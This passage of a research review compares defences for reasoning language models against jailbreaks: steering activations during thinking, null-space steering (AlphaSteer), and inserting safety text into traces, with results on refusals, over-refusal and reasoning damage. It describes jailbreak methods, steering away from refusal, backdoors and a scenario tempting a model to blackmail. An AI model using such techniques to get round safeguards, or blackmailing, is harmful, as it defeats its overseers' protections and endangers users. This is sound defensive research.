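This is the strongest published result for steering during thinking. It also suggests that steering need not cause the problem Joad and colleagues found in chat models, where adding a refusal direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. In a single run without the gate, Zhang and colleagues' edit raised refusals of StrongREJECT requests from 45% to 85%, but refusals of harmless prompts only from 4% to 11%. Refusals also rose more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen distillations. The edit is therefore fairly selective even when it applies to every request, perhaps because the model can still use a whole reasoning trace to assess what the user wants.

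The harmless prompts, though, were short tasks such as writing or explaining something, and few were likely to trigger a refusal. XSTest would be a much harder test for both the vector and the gate. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test on mathematics or coding.

The thinking edit's advantage over steering the prompt is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate single run, the gated prompt edit reached 74.4% on StrongREJECT and the thinking edit 76.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt edit's score also depended on how the researchers trained the vector, and ungated versions ranged from 59% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thinking edit complements prompt steering and doesn't always beat it.

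### Why the third token works

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at each of the first five thinking tokens, training a new vector for each. The table gives the percentage-point change in safe outputs on StrongREJECT without a gate.

| Edited thinking token | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6 | +9 | 0 |
| Second | +41 | +14 | +12 |
| Third | +50 | +39 | +18 |
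| Fourth | 0 | +37 | +12 |
| Fifth | −2 | +12 | +5 |

The vector caused the collapse at the fourth token in the Llama model. Using the third token's vector there, at the same size, brought the gain back to 45 points. With that vector, the gains stayed between 27 and 55 points from the second token to the sixth but fell to between 8 and 12 points from the seventh to the ninth, so a single edit has to come very early in these models.

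The most effective position seems to be where the model starts to frame the request, rather than a fixed point in the trace. The Llama model nearly always begins its trace with "Okay, so I'm". When Zhang and colleagues made the trace start with a neutral phrase such as "First," the most effective position moved later, to the fourth token after the phrase.

They confirmed this by separating the edit into two parts. In 94% of the StrongREJECT comparisons, steering changed the word after "so" from "I" to "the", which presumably led the trace to discuss what "the user" is asking for. The table shows the change in safe outputs.

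| Change at the third thinking token | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full edit | +50.7 points | +27.3 points |
| New next word, no edit to the activation | +49.6 points | +26.8 points |
| Edited activation, original next word | −0.2 points | +0.7 points |

About 98% of the benefit therefore comes from one ordinary word. The vector makes the model choose a different first word, and the reasoning is then safer because it continues from that word, not because the vector keeps the model in a safer state. This explains why an edit at the last layer worked about as well as one in the middle, with 79% and 77% safe outputs respectively in a single-run comparison. It also makes Li and colleagues' results more plausible, since two of their three models are DeepSeek-R1 distillations and their edit could only have changed the first word.

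The result for steering is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. If changing one word gives the same protection, a defender could insert that word without changing the activations. The finding applies only to one vector, one position and one model. A vector that stayed active throughout the trace might affect more than the trace's opening.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the same model to predict whether its output would be unsafe. On StrongREJECT, the probes were most accurate at a later token than the one where steering with a fixed vector worked best. Their AUROC rose from 0.65 for the prompt to 0.71 at the third thinking token and 0.75 at the fifth, while the benefit of steering peaked at the second token and had fallen by about half by the fifth.

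The large gains may be specific to distilled models. Qwen3-8B produced safe outputs on roughly 80% of the harmful prompts without steering. An edit at the first thinking token improved its StrongREJECT result by about 6 points, while an edit at the fifth worsened it by about 5. This was a single run, and the model had less room to improve. It may also depend less on its opening words, in which case one early edit would not be enough.

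Yang, Yu and colleagues ran the other substantial trial on a thinking token. They steered two of the same distillations at the first generated token and cut the attack success rate by more than half. Zhang and colleagues gained little at that position in the Llama model, where a comma almost always follows "Okay" and a single-layer edit has little to change. Yang, Yu and colleagues set a separate strength at each layer, so their edit could also affect later tokens through attention.

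### Steering more than one token

Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token, five tokens and every generated token, starting in each case from the last token of the prompt. They measured safety with HarmBench and general ability with MMLU-Pro. On OLMo 3 7B, short steering kept most of the safety gain from steering throughout and did less damage to general ability.

That is a point in favour of brief steering, but its relevance to thinking is unclear. In their example of a steered refusal, the model opens with "Sorry" immediately after the prompt, so the safety tests may not have included a thinking phase. Their tests on mathematics problems, which steered the format of the final answer, provide a stronger clue. Steering only the first one or five tokens still affected the format after the model had reasoned to a solution, so an early edit can influence a much later answer.

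*TrustMI* (2026) provides further evidence that steering can still affect a model's behaviour after unsteered reasoning. It uses a vector that controls how much Qwen3.5-9B trusts its user, and applies it only to the user's message. It tests the model on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks to carry out with tools and matched harmless ones. Steering towards more trust led to more harmful behaviour and fewer refusals, even when the model wrote an unsteered thinking trace before acting.

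Steering toward less trust lowered the model's score on the harmless tasks much less when the model was thinking. The score fell from 73.7% to 68.7% with thinking, and from 68.6% to 54.0% without it. The trace may have helped the model recover from unjustified suspicion. If refusal steering behaves the same way, steering only the prompt could cause less over-refusal than steering both the prompt and the thinking, though nobody has compared the two.

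### Which attacks the trials covered

The trials used very different harmful prompts, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other. For example, without steering, 18% of the Qwen-7B distillation's answers to Li and colleagues' held-out prompts were unsafe, while about 80% of its outputs on Zhang and colleagues' StrongREJECT prompts did not count as safe.

| Trial | Tokens edited | Harmful prompts | Test on harmless prompts |
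|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Not specified | Direct requests and four jailbreak sets | XSTest |
| Li and colleagues | Prompt | Direct requests and jailbreaks, mixed | General ability only |
| Batra and colleagues | Last prompt token | Privacy scenarios | Usefulness of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | One early thinking token | Direct requests | 500 everyday instructions |
| Zhu and Zhu | Last prompt token, sometimes generated tokens | HarmBench | General ability only |

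Zheng and colleagues tested the broadest set of attacks, including prompts tailored to each model using two methods, GCG and PAIR. They don't report whether the attacker could see the effect of the steering and adjust to it. None of the other papers reports an attacker who knew about the defence.

The lack of jailbreak tests is a serious gap for the edit to the third thinking token, because the edit depends on these models opening their traces in the same way, as they nearly always do for direct requests. A jailbreak that changed the opening could move the critical word to a position where the edit no longer acts, much as Zhang and colleagues' own neutral phrases did. A defender could detect that position in each trace instead of always editing the third token, but that version is untested.

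## How steering strength affects coherent reasoning

The two best trials of steering during thinking each edit a single token. If a defender doubts that one edit will stop a determined attacker, they could raise the steering strength α or steer more tokens. Either change could keep the model from reasoning properly, a risk researchers have measured far less often than refusal.

### Why long traces may be more fragile

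Researchers often add the refusal vector to a chat model at every generated token, as Cheng and colleagues did. A chat model might answer in 100 tokens, while a reasoning model can think for 10,000 tokens before it answers, so the same method could add the vector 10,000 times instead of 100.

The applications also affect each other, because each later token depends on the altered activations and words before it.

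A steering strength that looks harmless in a chat model could ruin a long reasoning trace, because each additional token is another chance for an error. Suppose that steering gives each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an error from which the model never recovers. A 100-token answer would then avoid such errors 99% of the time, but a 10,000-token trace would avoid them only 37% of the time. Doubling the risk per token would lower these figures to 98% and 14%.

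This argument is not based on measurements, and its weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models nearly always recovered from a disturbance to the trace. However, they disturbed each trace only once, whereas a vector that stays active would keep acting while the model tries to recover.

The closest measurement comes from Yang, Meier and colleagues, who found that steering away from refusal worked far better when the model could rewrite its trace. This supports the idea that altered words in the trace affect the outcome, but they didn't measure the quality of the reasoning. In the traces they inspected, the steered model left out the ethical justifications it normally gave, which changes the content of the reasoning but doesn't necessarily make it incoherent.

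Two results from the defence trials also fit the argument. Zhu and Zhu found that brief steering damaged general ability less than steering throughout, and Li and colleagues got degenerate text when they steered eight thinking tokens. A direct test would hold α fixed, vary the number of steered thinking tokens and score the model on long problems, but nobody seems to have published one.

### A constraint to protect harmless prompts

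If the added vector shrank to zero on harmless input, a defender could steer strongly without damaging ordinary reasoning. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried to achieve this with linear algebra. Instead of adding the same vector r to every activation h, they multiply h by a matrix Δ and add the result:

h' = h + αΔh.

For harmless activations, Δh should be zero. If the columns of a matrix B are the activations of many harmless prompts, the requirement is

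ΔB = 0.

Each row of Δ must therefore be at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors that satisfy this condition form the left null space of B.

To find the null space, Sheng and colleagues compute BBᵀ, whose size depends on the length of an activation and not on the number of prompts. For any vector x,

xᵀBBᵀx = ‖Bᵀx‖².

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between x and the harmless activations. It is zero only if x is at right angles to all of them, so the eigenvectors of BBᵀ with eigenvalue zero span the null space. With those eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. Since UᵀB = 0, the product PB is also zero. Any matrix of the form Δ = WP satisfies the requirement, because ΔB = WPB = 0 for any W.

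This leaves W free for the safety goal. If the columns of M are activations from harmful prompts, and R repeats the refusal vector r once for each of them, Sheng and colleagues choose W to minimise

‖WPM − R‖² + β‖WP‖².

The first term makes the added vector close to r on harmful prompts, and the second keeps the matrix small to avoid overfitting.

Suppose each activation had three numbers, and the third was zero for every harmless prompt. P would then keep only the third number. If a typical harmful prompt has the activation (2, 2, 2), r is (−4, 0, 2), and we ignore the small penalty, the fitted matrix adds r multiplied by half of the third number.

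| Activation | Part kept by P | Vector added at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful prompt, (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−4, 0, 2) |
| Harmless thinking token, (3, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) |

The last row shows the danger for reasoning models. The derivation only guarantees protection for activations like those in B. Sheng and colleagues built B from the last-token activations of about 14,000 prompts, so it contained no activations from thinking tokens.

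The protection is also only approximate for prompts. With more prompts than dimensions, generally no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so Sheng and colleagues treated the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of harmless test activations lay in the remaining 40% of directions, depending on the layer. The other 0.7% to 4.1% of the squared length passes through P, so the part that gets through is about 8% to 20% as long as the activation.

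In chat models, this was small enough. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. The math scores come from 100 questions per set.

| Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | MATH 500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 97% | 67% | 96% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 72% | 2% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 65% | 95% |

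The scores near zero could reflect broken reasoning or refusals to do the mathematics, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. CAST, another method in the comparison, uses a gate to select which prompts to steer. It also scored 0% on both mathematics sets, although the model still answered 94% of the XSTest questions. Sheng and colleagues traced the 0% scores to the gate, which had misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests.

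### What happened in thinking models

Sheng and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether AlphaSteer would work on large reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues later tested it on Qwen3 models in thinking mode as part of their evaluation of Self-Guard. The table shows results without a defence and with AlphaSteer.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 20.0% | 73.3% → 23.3% | 80.0% → 23.3% |
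| MATH 500 | 89.6% → 73.4% | 92.2% → 65.8% | 92.8% → 73.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5% → 30.8% | 53.0% → 27.2% | 56.6% → 37.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.8% → 60.8% | 72.2% → 63.2% | 75.6% → 71.2% |
| HarmBench attack success | 40.8% → 39.5% | 35.5% → 36.3% | 38.0% → 30.8% |

With AlphaSteer, the 8B model solved only 7 of the 30 competition problems in AIME, down from 22, even though the method's constraint was meant to protect reasoning. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench didn't improve at all, so it reasoned worse without the gain in safety that defenders usually get in return.

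The test results fit the argument about long traces. AIME problems usually require long reasoning, and AIME scores fell the most, while MMLU-Pro scores fell by only 4 to 9 points. But AIME problems are also the hardest, so any kind of damage to a model might lower its AIME scores more.

The 8B model's 27.2% on GPQA could mean that it was close to guessing, since the questions have four options. It could also mean that half of the traces never reached an answer and the other half were as good as before, since the score is about half of the original 53.0%. Zheng and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens, so a trace stuck in a loop would probably score the same as a finished trace with a wrong answer.

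B's lack of thinking tokens is the most plausible explanation for the lost accuracy. Sheng and colleagues' tests show that B's coverage affects performance. When they built B from 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered 58% of the harmless XSTest questions instead of 91%, and its MATH score fell from 46% to 37%.

Leaving a topic out of the harmless data mattered much less. Without any mathematics in that data, Llama scored 48% on MATH, and the largest loss on either mathematics set in any of three models was four points. The end of a mathematics prompt apparently resembles the end of other prompts closely enough for P to work. A token in the middle of a long calculation may not resemble them as closely, because the model is continuing its own working. If so, P would let through more of each activation, and the model would receive a partial refusal vector thousands of times.

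This doesn't explain why harmful answers continued. Δ may have produced a vector that was too weak to prevent them but strong enough to disrupt a long calculation. In chat models, the effect can change quickly with strength. Against a jailbreak that scrambles the characters of a request, AlphaSteer's defence success rate on Llama was 2% at α = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues list layers and strengths for their own method but not for AlphaSteer, so poorly chosen settings could be part of the problem.

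Steering probably did not make the 8B model's text generally incoherent. Zheng and colleagues measured attack success with Llama Guard, which tends to classify incoherent text as safe. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison of judges, Llama Guard classified every reply to one encoded jailbreak as safe, while GPT-4o, which required an explicit refusal, classified none as safe. If AlphaSteer had turned the replies to harmful requests into nonsense, the attack success rate should have fallen. The damage seems to have been greater on long mathematics problems than on harmful requests. Steering probably did not cause blanket refusal either, because the model's F1 score on XSTest rose slightly, from 0.831 to 0.845.

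The two papers have four authors in common. A careless implementation is therefore less likely, since the group knew AlphaSteer well and had no obvious reason to discredit its own earlier work. But AlphaSteer was still a competitor to the new method, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. A simple check would be to measure the length of Δh along ordinary thinking traces, then add thinking tokens to B and see whether accuracy recovers.

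The result is a warning about AlphaSteer, but it doesn't prove that all steering harms a thinking model's reasoning. Self-Guard's own vector had little effect on reasoning in the same tests. Fine-tuning can do similar damage. SafeKey, a defence that trains the model on safety examples, lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME score from 73.3% to 33.3%.

### Models that never stop thinking

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, describes how GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning fails, which accuracy scores don't show. The researchers steered the model with a harmfulness vector, a refusal vector and a mismatch vector, which tracks whether the written reasoning fits the prompt.

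| Vector | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Shifts behaviour smoothly, but reduces capability at high strength |
| Refusal | Changes behaviour abruptly and drives the model into endless deliberation |
| Mismatch, positive strength | Makes the model doubt itself and reason in recursive loops |
| Mismatch, negative strength | Makes the model comply at once |

Of the three vectors, the refusal vector separated the two groups of activations best but was the hardest to steer with, so a defender who chose a vector by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong one. For this model, the harmfulness vector looks like the better starting point because the model responds to it gradually as steering strength increases, which gives a defender some chance of finding a strength that helps without doing much damage.

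Reasoning models can also fail by deliberating endlessly, which chat models can't do in the same way. A chat model steered too hard gives a bad answer, while a reasoning model may keep writing plausible sentences about whether to help and never answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw something similar in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B when they removed a refusal vector, so steering in either direction may cause the problem.

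The mismatch vector suggests one way loops could start. Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt such as "Wait" often help models recover from errors. But if steering makes a model express doubt about every conclusion, even correct ones, the model could keep rechecking its answers without stopping. A vector meant to encourage caution could accidentally have this effect, although the case study covers only one model.

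### A dose curve for refusals

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, includes one of the few published curves of refusal against steering strength in a reasoning model. Activation consistency training fine-tunes a model on pairs of prompts, with a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it in each pair. It penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's activations on the jailbreak and the original model's activations on the plain request. The comparison covers only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts, typically about six template tokens that lead into the thinking phase.

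To turn this training into a vector, Shah and colleagues averaged the change in activations at those tokens, layer by layer:

d = mean(trained model − original model),

and scaled d to length 1. They then added αd to the original Qwen3-8B at its later layers.

| α | Effect on jailbreak prompts | False refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little change | Near zero |
| About 5 | More refusals | Near zero |
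| 10 | Nearly all refused | About 21% |

Subtracting the vector from the trained model had the opposite effect, and the two models' refusal rates crossed near α = 5. Protection at that strength was therefore probably only partial, while the near-total protection at α = 10 came with false refusals on about one in five harmless prompts. The best setting may lie between 5 and 10. On prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, false refusals might begin at lower strengths.

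As with other steering vectors, a defender can't carry these values of α over to a different vector or model.

The curve also shows only refusals. Shah and colleagues measured general ability only in the fine-tuned models, not the steered one, so at α = 5, Qwen3-8B might reason worse even if it refuses no harmless prompts. They mention false refusals and sensitivity to the choice of layer as known problems with steering.

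A practical objection is that a defender needs the fine-tuned model to compute d and could simply deploy that model. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time against the fine-tuned version in four of the five model families tested. In a separate test, Shah and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a trace that favoured helping, and the fine-tuned models still tended to refuse. Training at about six template tokens can evidently have an effect that lasts through such a trace. This makes it less obvious that a defender needs to steer thousands of thinking tokens, although fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so can still influence every later token.

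### Strength is not a simple dial

Increasing the strength of d from α = 1 to α = 10 produced more refusals. Steering vectors don't always behave this way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a language model toward four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector steers toward only one task, and that task is different each time.

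In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each to steer for a different task. When he added them, the sum steered for an unrelated third task. So testing each direction separately wouldn't show what their sum does in defences such as Li and colleagues' method, which adds the directions for every safety principle that its gate switches on.

Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, so they show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Difference-in-means vectors might be better behaved, and GPT-OSS-120B's smooth response to the harmfulness vector is the kind a defender would hope for. Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural and replies that averages of activations are odd too. He accepts that some directions may have effects proportional to steering strength.

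The counterexample is a reason for defenders not to extrapolate from one steering strength to another. A vector that is safe at α = 2 and α = 4 may have a different effect at α = 8, and the first problem to appear may not be a milder form of a later failure. In a small ablation by Li and colleagues, α = 2.0 worked better than weaker or stronger steering, which is consistent with this caution.

### What a dose test should measure

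Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. They used steering to try to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking any of the models.

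A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, which gives steering little opportunity to disrupt the output. Even when a model reasons before it chooses, a multiple-choice test may understate the damage. AlphaSteer lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 4 points on MMLU-Pro but by 57 on AIME. Shah and colleagues relied on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, to check the general ability of their jailbreak-trained models.

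A good test of how steering strength affects reasoning would use problems that need long reasoning and score the final written answers at several strengths. AIME is suitable, but it has only 30 problems. With a baseline score of 73%, a single run can't reliably detect a loss of less than about 20 points, so researchers would need repeated runs or a larger set such as MATH 500. The test should also vary the number of steered tokens, because a strength that doesn't harm reasoning when applied to one token may do so when applied to ten thousand.

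In the same runs, researchers should record the length of each trace, whether it contains loops, and whether it finishes before the token limit. Length matters even when the answers stay correct, because a steered model might need twice as many tokens to reach them. Very short traces can also be a problem, since the model may have stopped checking its work.

Evaluations should count unfinished traces separately from refusals and compliance. Suppose a steered model refuses 30 of 100 harmful prompts, complies with 30 and never finishes the other 40. The 30% attack success rate looks like a good defence, even though the model refused fewer than a third of the prompts. If the model also fails to finish 40 of 100 harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate doesn't include those failures, because a trace without an answer isn't a refusal. Evaluations should report both rates and the share of unfinished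 traces at every steering strength, and the harmless prompts should include some that sound dangerous.

Researchers should also repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. Harabor and colleagues did this for one of their directions, built from a published probe for hidden behaviour, and found that it worked no better than random vectors. In a safety trial, this control would show how much of any drop in attack success comes from the refusal direction and how much from disrupting the model.

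## Trials of inserting safety text instead of steering activations

A defender can also redirect a model's thinking by inserting text into its reasoning trace. Software pauses the model, adds a phrase such as "Wait, think safely", and lets the model continue as if it had written the phrase itself. This is the main alternative to activation steering. It doesn't require finding a vector or choosing a layer and steering strength, and anyone who reads the trace can see what the defender added.

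In the strongest trial of steering during thinking, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of their edit came from one changed word, which makes inserting safety text a serious alternative to steering. They also forced the Llama-8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 to begin its reasoning trace with neutral phrases, with and without the steering vector. The table gives the share of safe outputs on StrongREJECT.

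| Forced opening | No vector | Vector at its best position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 83% |
| "First," | 64% | 76% |
| "Initially," | 65% | 80% |
| "First, let me think." | 78% | 86% |

The last opening doesn't mention safety, yet it produced most of the vector's gain without any steering. Much of the vector's effect may therefore come from preventing this model's usual opening, "Okay, so I'm". The published results cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether these openings also make the model refuse more harmless ones.

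### SafeThink

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe SafeThink, which inserts text only when the reasoning looks unsafe. They tested it on six open models that reason about images and text. After each reasoning step, Llama Guard 3 scores the trace so far from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

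To find this phrase, they had GPT-4 suggest short corrections for unsafe traces, then chose the one that most reliably led to a safe next step while changing the model's predictions little. Candidates that expressed doubt without mentioning safety, such as "Wait, think again", didn't work. The neutral openings did work, but they replaced the very start of the trace and were tested on requests that weren't jailbreaks.

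Ghosal and colleagues also sampled up to 20 versions of a step without the phrase. Even the safest scored below the threshold, but two samples were enough to reach it when the phrase was inserted. In the three models they tested this way, inserted text therefore produced safe reasoning that the models would hardly ever write on their own.

The claim that a few steps suffice comes from an experiment in which SafeThink could act only during the first m steps of the trace. In three model-benchmark pairings, the attack success rate dropped steeply and levelled off by m = 3, often by m = 2. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the early steps setting the plan that later steps elaborate, which fits the resampling evidence that outcomes settle early. They didn't test reminders that begin late, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would fail.

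The next table gives one attack success rate for each model. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses had harmful content in its trace or answer, which is a strict standard.

| Model | Jailbreak benchmark | No defence | SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Hades | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| LlamaV-o1 | JailbreakV-28K | 63.3% | 5.7% |
| Vision-R1 | MM-SafetyBench | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| LLaVA-CoT | MM-SafetyBench | 58.1% | 7.9% |
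| OpenVLThinker | FigStep | 49.2% | 4.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker | JailbreakV-28K | 20.4% | 4.4% |

In a comparison of defences on five of the models, SafeThink lowered the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 5.3%. Average accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, stayed at 63.5%. SafePath, a method from *SAFEPATH* (2025) that opens every trace with a sentence about safety, lowered the attack success rate only to 31.8% and reduced accuracy to 60.9%.

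The steady MathVista score shows that SafeThink does not disrupt ordinary reasoning, but it is little evidence about over-refusal because classifiers rarely flag mathematics problems as unsafe. The threshold for inserting text works somewhat like steering strength, since a stricter threshold triggers more insertions. When Ghosal and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, MathVista accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% in R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% in LlamaV-o1.

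### Text and a vector on the same model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues adapted SafeThink to the Llama-8B distillation and compared it with their own gated edit at the third thinking token. The adapted version monitored the first three reasoning steps and could insert up to three phrases.

| Measure | Vector | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs, StrongREJECT | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| Safe outputs, SORRY-Bench prompts | 74.5% | 80.5% |
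| Everyday instructions refused | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Usefulness of answers to those instructions (0–100) | 91.4 | 92.0 |

Inserting text did better than the steering vector on harmful prompts and about equally well on harmless ones. But the comparison favours SafeThink, because Llama Guard 3 both monitored its reasoning and judged the final outputs. SafeThink could have the model rewrite steps that Llama Guard 3 flagged, while the vector was applied without that feedback. The gap might be smaller with a different judge.

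The vector method used far less computation than SafeThink. Over 3,669 requests, SafeThink called its monitor, an 8-billion-parameter model, 15,810 times, or about four times per request. The vector method needed one simple calculation for the gate and at most one addition.

### A direction that decides when to insert text

SafeCompass avoids the separate monitor by reading the model's own activations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCompass*, compute a new safety direction at several points in the trace. At each point, they copy the prompt and the reasoning so far into two parallel branches. They append safety-related text to one branch and meaningless filler of the same length to the other. The direction is the difference between the top-layer activations at the last token of each branch:

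d = h(with safety text) − h(with filler).

Adding any text moves the activation, so the filler branch subtracts that general effect. The safety score is the cosine similarity between d and the current activation h. If the score falls below a threshold, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to assess the ethics of the task and keep its response safe.

Suppose that activations have two numbers, the threshold is 0.5, and d is (0, 4) at two successive checks. If the activation at the first check is (1, 3), the score is 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 and the trace continues unchanged. If the activation at the second check is (3, 1), the score is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the software inserts the sentence.

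SafeCompass therefore uses the direction to detect when to intervene, then intervenes by inserting text. Li and colleagues also use activations to decide when to intervene, but then add vectors. Zheng and colleagues start with a safety prompt and add a vector as well. The top layer is a poor place to add a vector, but SafeCompass can use it because it only reads the activations there.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that their method had the lowest attack success rate of the defences they tested against nine jailbreaks. According to the ICML summary of *SafeCompass*, it reduced successful attacks by up to ten times. Safety barely improved when they inserted text at points where the score was above the threshold. This suggests that the score identifies where a reminder is useful, although the small improvement could also be because traces that are already safe have little room to improve.

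Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that SafeCompass intervened in 18.54% of cases. They don't name the exact set of prompts, but the figure appears alongside their results on harmless queries, so it probably refers to those. If so, nearly one harmless query in five received a safety reminder. They describe the resulting over-refusal as negligible, which would mean that the model usually helped despite the reminder.

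### Inserting text at random

Careful timing may not be necessary. In another experiment from 2026, researchers compared three ways of editing a trace while a model writes it: inserting a fixed sentence at random points, replacing passages that contain certain phrases, and making the model rewrite those passages until the phrases disappear. They tried all three in five settings, including one that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Random insertion generally worked best. Replacement was competitive only in a setting about cheating on tasks, and rewriting didn't help.

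Rewriting failed, which matches what Ghosal and colleagues saw when they sampled 20 versions of a step. A model heading toward some behaviour tends to express the same plan in different words, so a defender has to add something from outside the model.

The success of random insertion is weaker evidence about timing because the detectors were lists of phrases that often missed their targets. In a sample of 30 failed replacements, 25 failed because the detector missed a phrase. A gate that reads activations might do much better. The researchers also measured only whether the edit changed the targeted behaviour, but a gate's main purpose is to protect harmless requests. The only setting about harmful requests pushed the model toward compliance, so it doesn't test inserted text as a defence.

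### An independent test of three text methods

Ri and colleagues tested three methods that other groups had developed, on the four models they had also probed and resampled. They used the same harmful prompts as before and 2,885 harmless ones.

The training-free version of SafePath starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first." Progressive self-reflection (PSR) pauses every 32 tokens and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. If so, PSR discards those tokens and samples new ones. SafeRemind, from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A drop in entropy may mean the model is settling on how to respond, so SafeRemind then inserts a question about whether the request is harmful.

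Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

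No method improved both rates in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that inserted text either does little or makes models refuse more requests of all kinds. They think the model just continues the cautious opening it was given, without reasoning any better.

That description is fair for Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B but too harsh for the other two models. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones shows this, since the result would be zero for a model that treated both kinds alike.

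| Model | Gap without defence | Gap with SafePath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 points | 18 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 8 points | 20 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 points | −4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 points | 29 points |

SafePath made Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, although both models also refused more harmless prompts. It made Phi-4-Reasoning refuse harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

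Ri and colleagues found a similar trade-off with fine-tuning. They trained models on STAR-1, which beat Self-Guard on HarmBench in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. The training lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B to 41.0% but raised the model's over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 45.5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. Inserting text had smaller benefits and smaller side effects in these two models.

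### What the rates mean for 100,000 requests

Most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. At the rates Ri and colleagues measured, adding SafePath would have these effects.

| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 869 → 682 | 706 → 307 |
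| Harmless requests refused | 5,940 → 13,365 | 20,988 → 48,609 |
| Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented | 40 | 69 |

The harmless prompts in this test are unusually hard, so refusing almost half of them doesn't mean a model would refuse almost half of all harmless requests, which no developer would accept. Ri and colleagues took the prompts from collections such as OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, whose makers chose prompts that sound dangerous. Refusal rates vary widely even among such collections. Without any defence, Olmo-3-7B-Think refused 24% of the OR-Bench prompts but only 4% of those in XSTest.

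If instead 2% of the harmless requests resemble the test prompts and the models never refuse the rest, SafePath would cause about 150 extra refusals in Qwen3-8B and 550 in Olmo-3-7B-Think. That is 0.8 and 1.4 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which many developers might accept.

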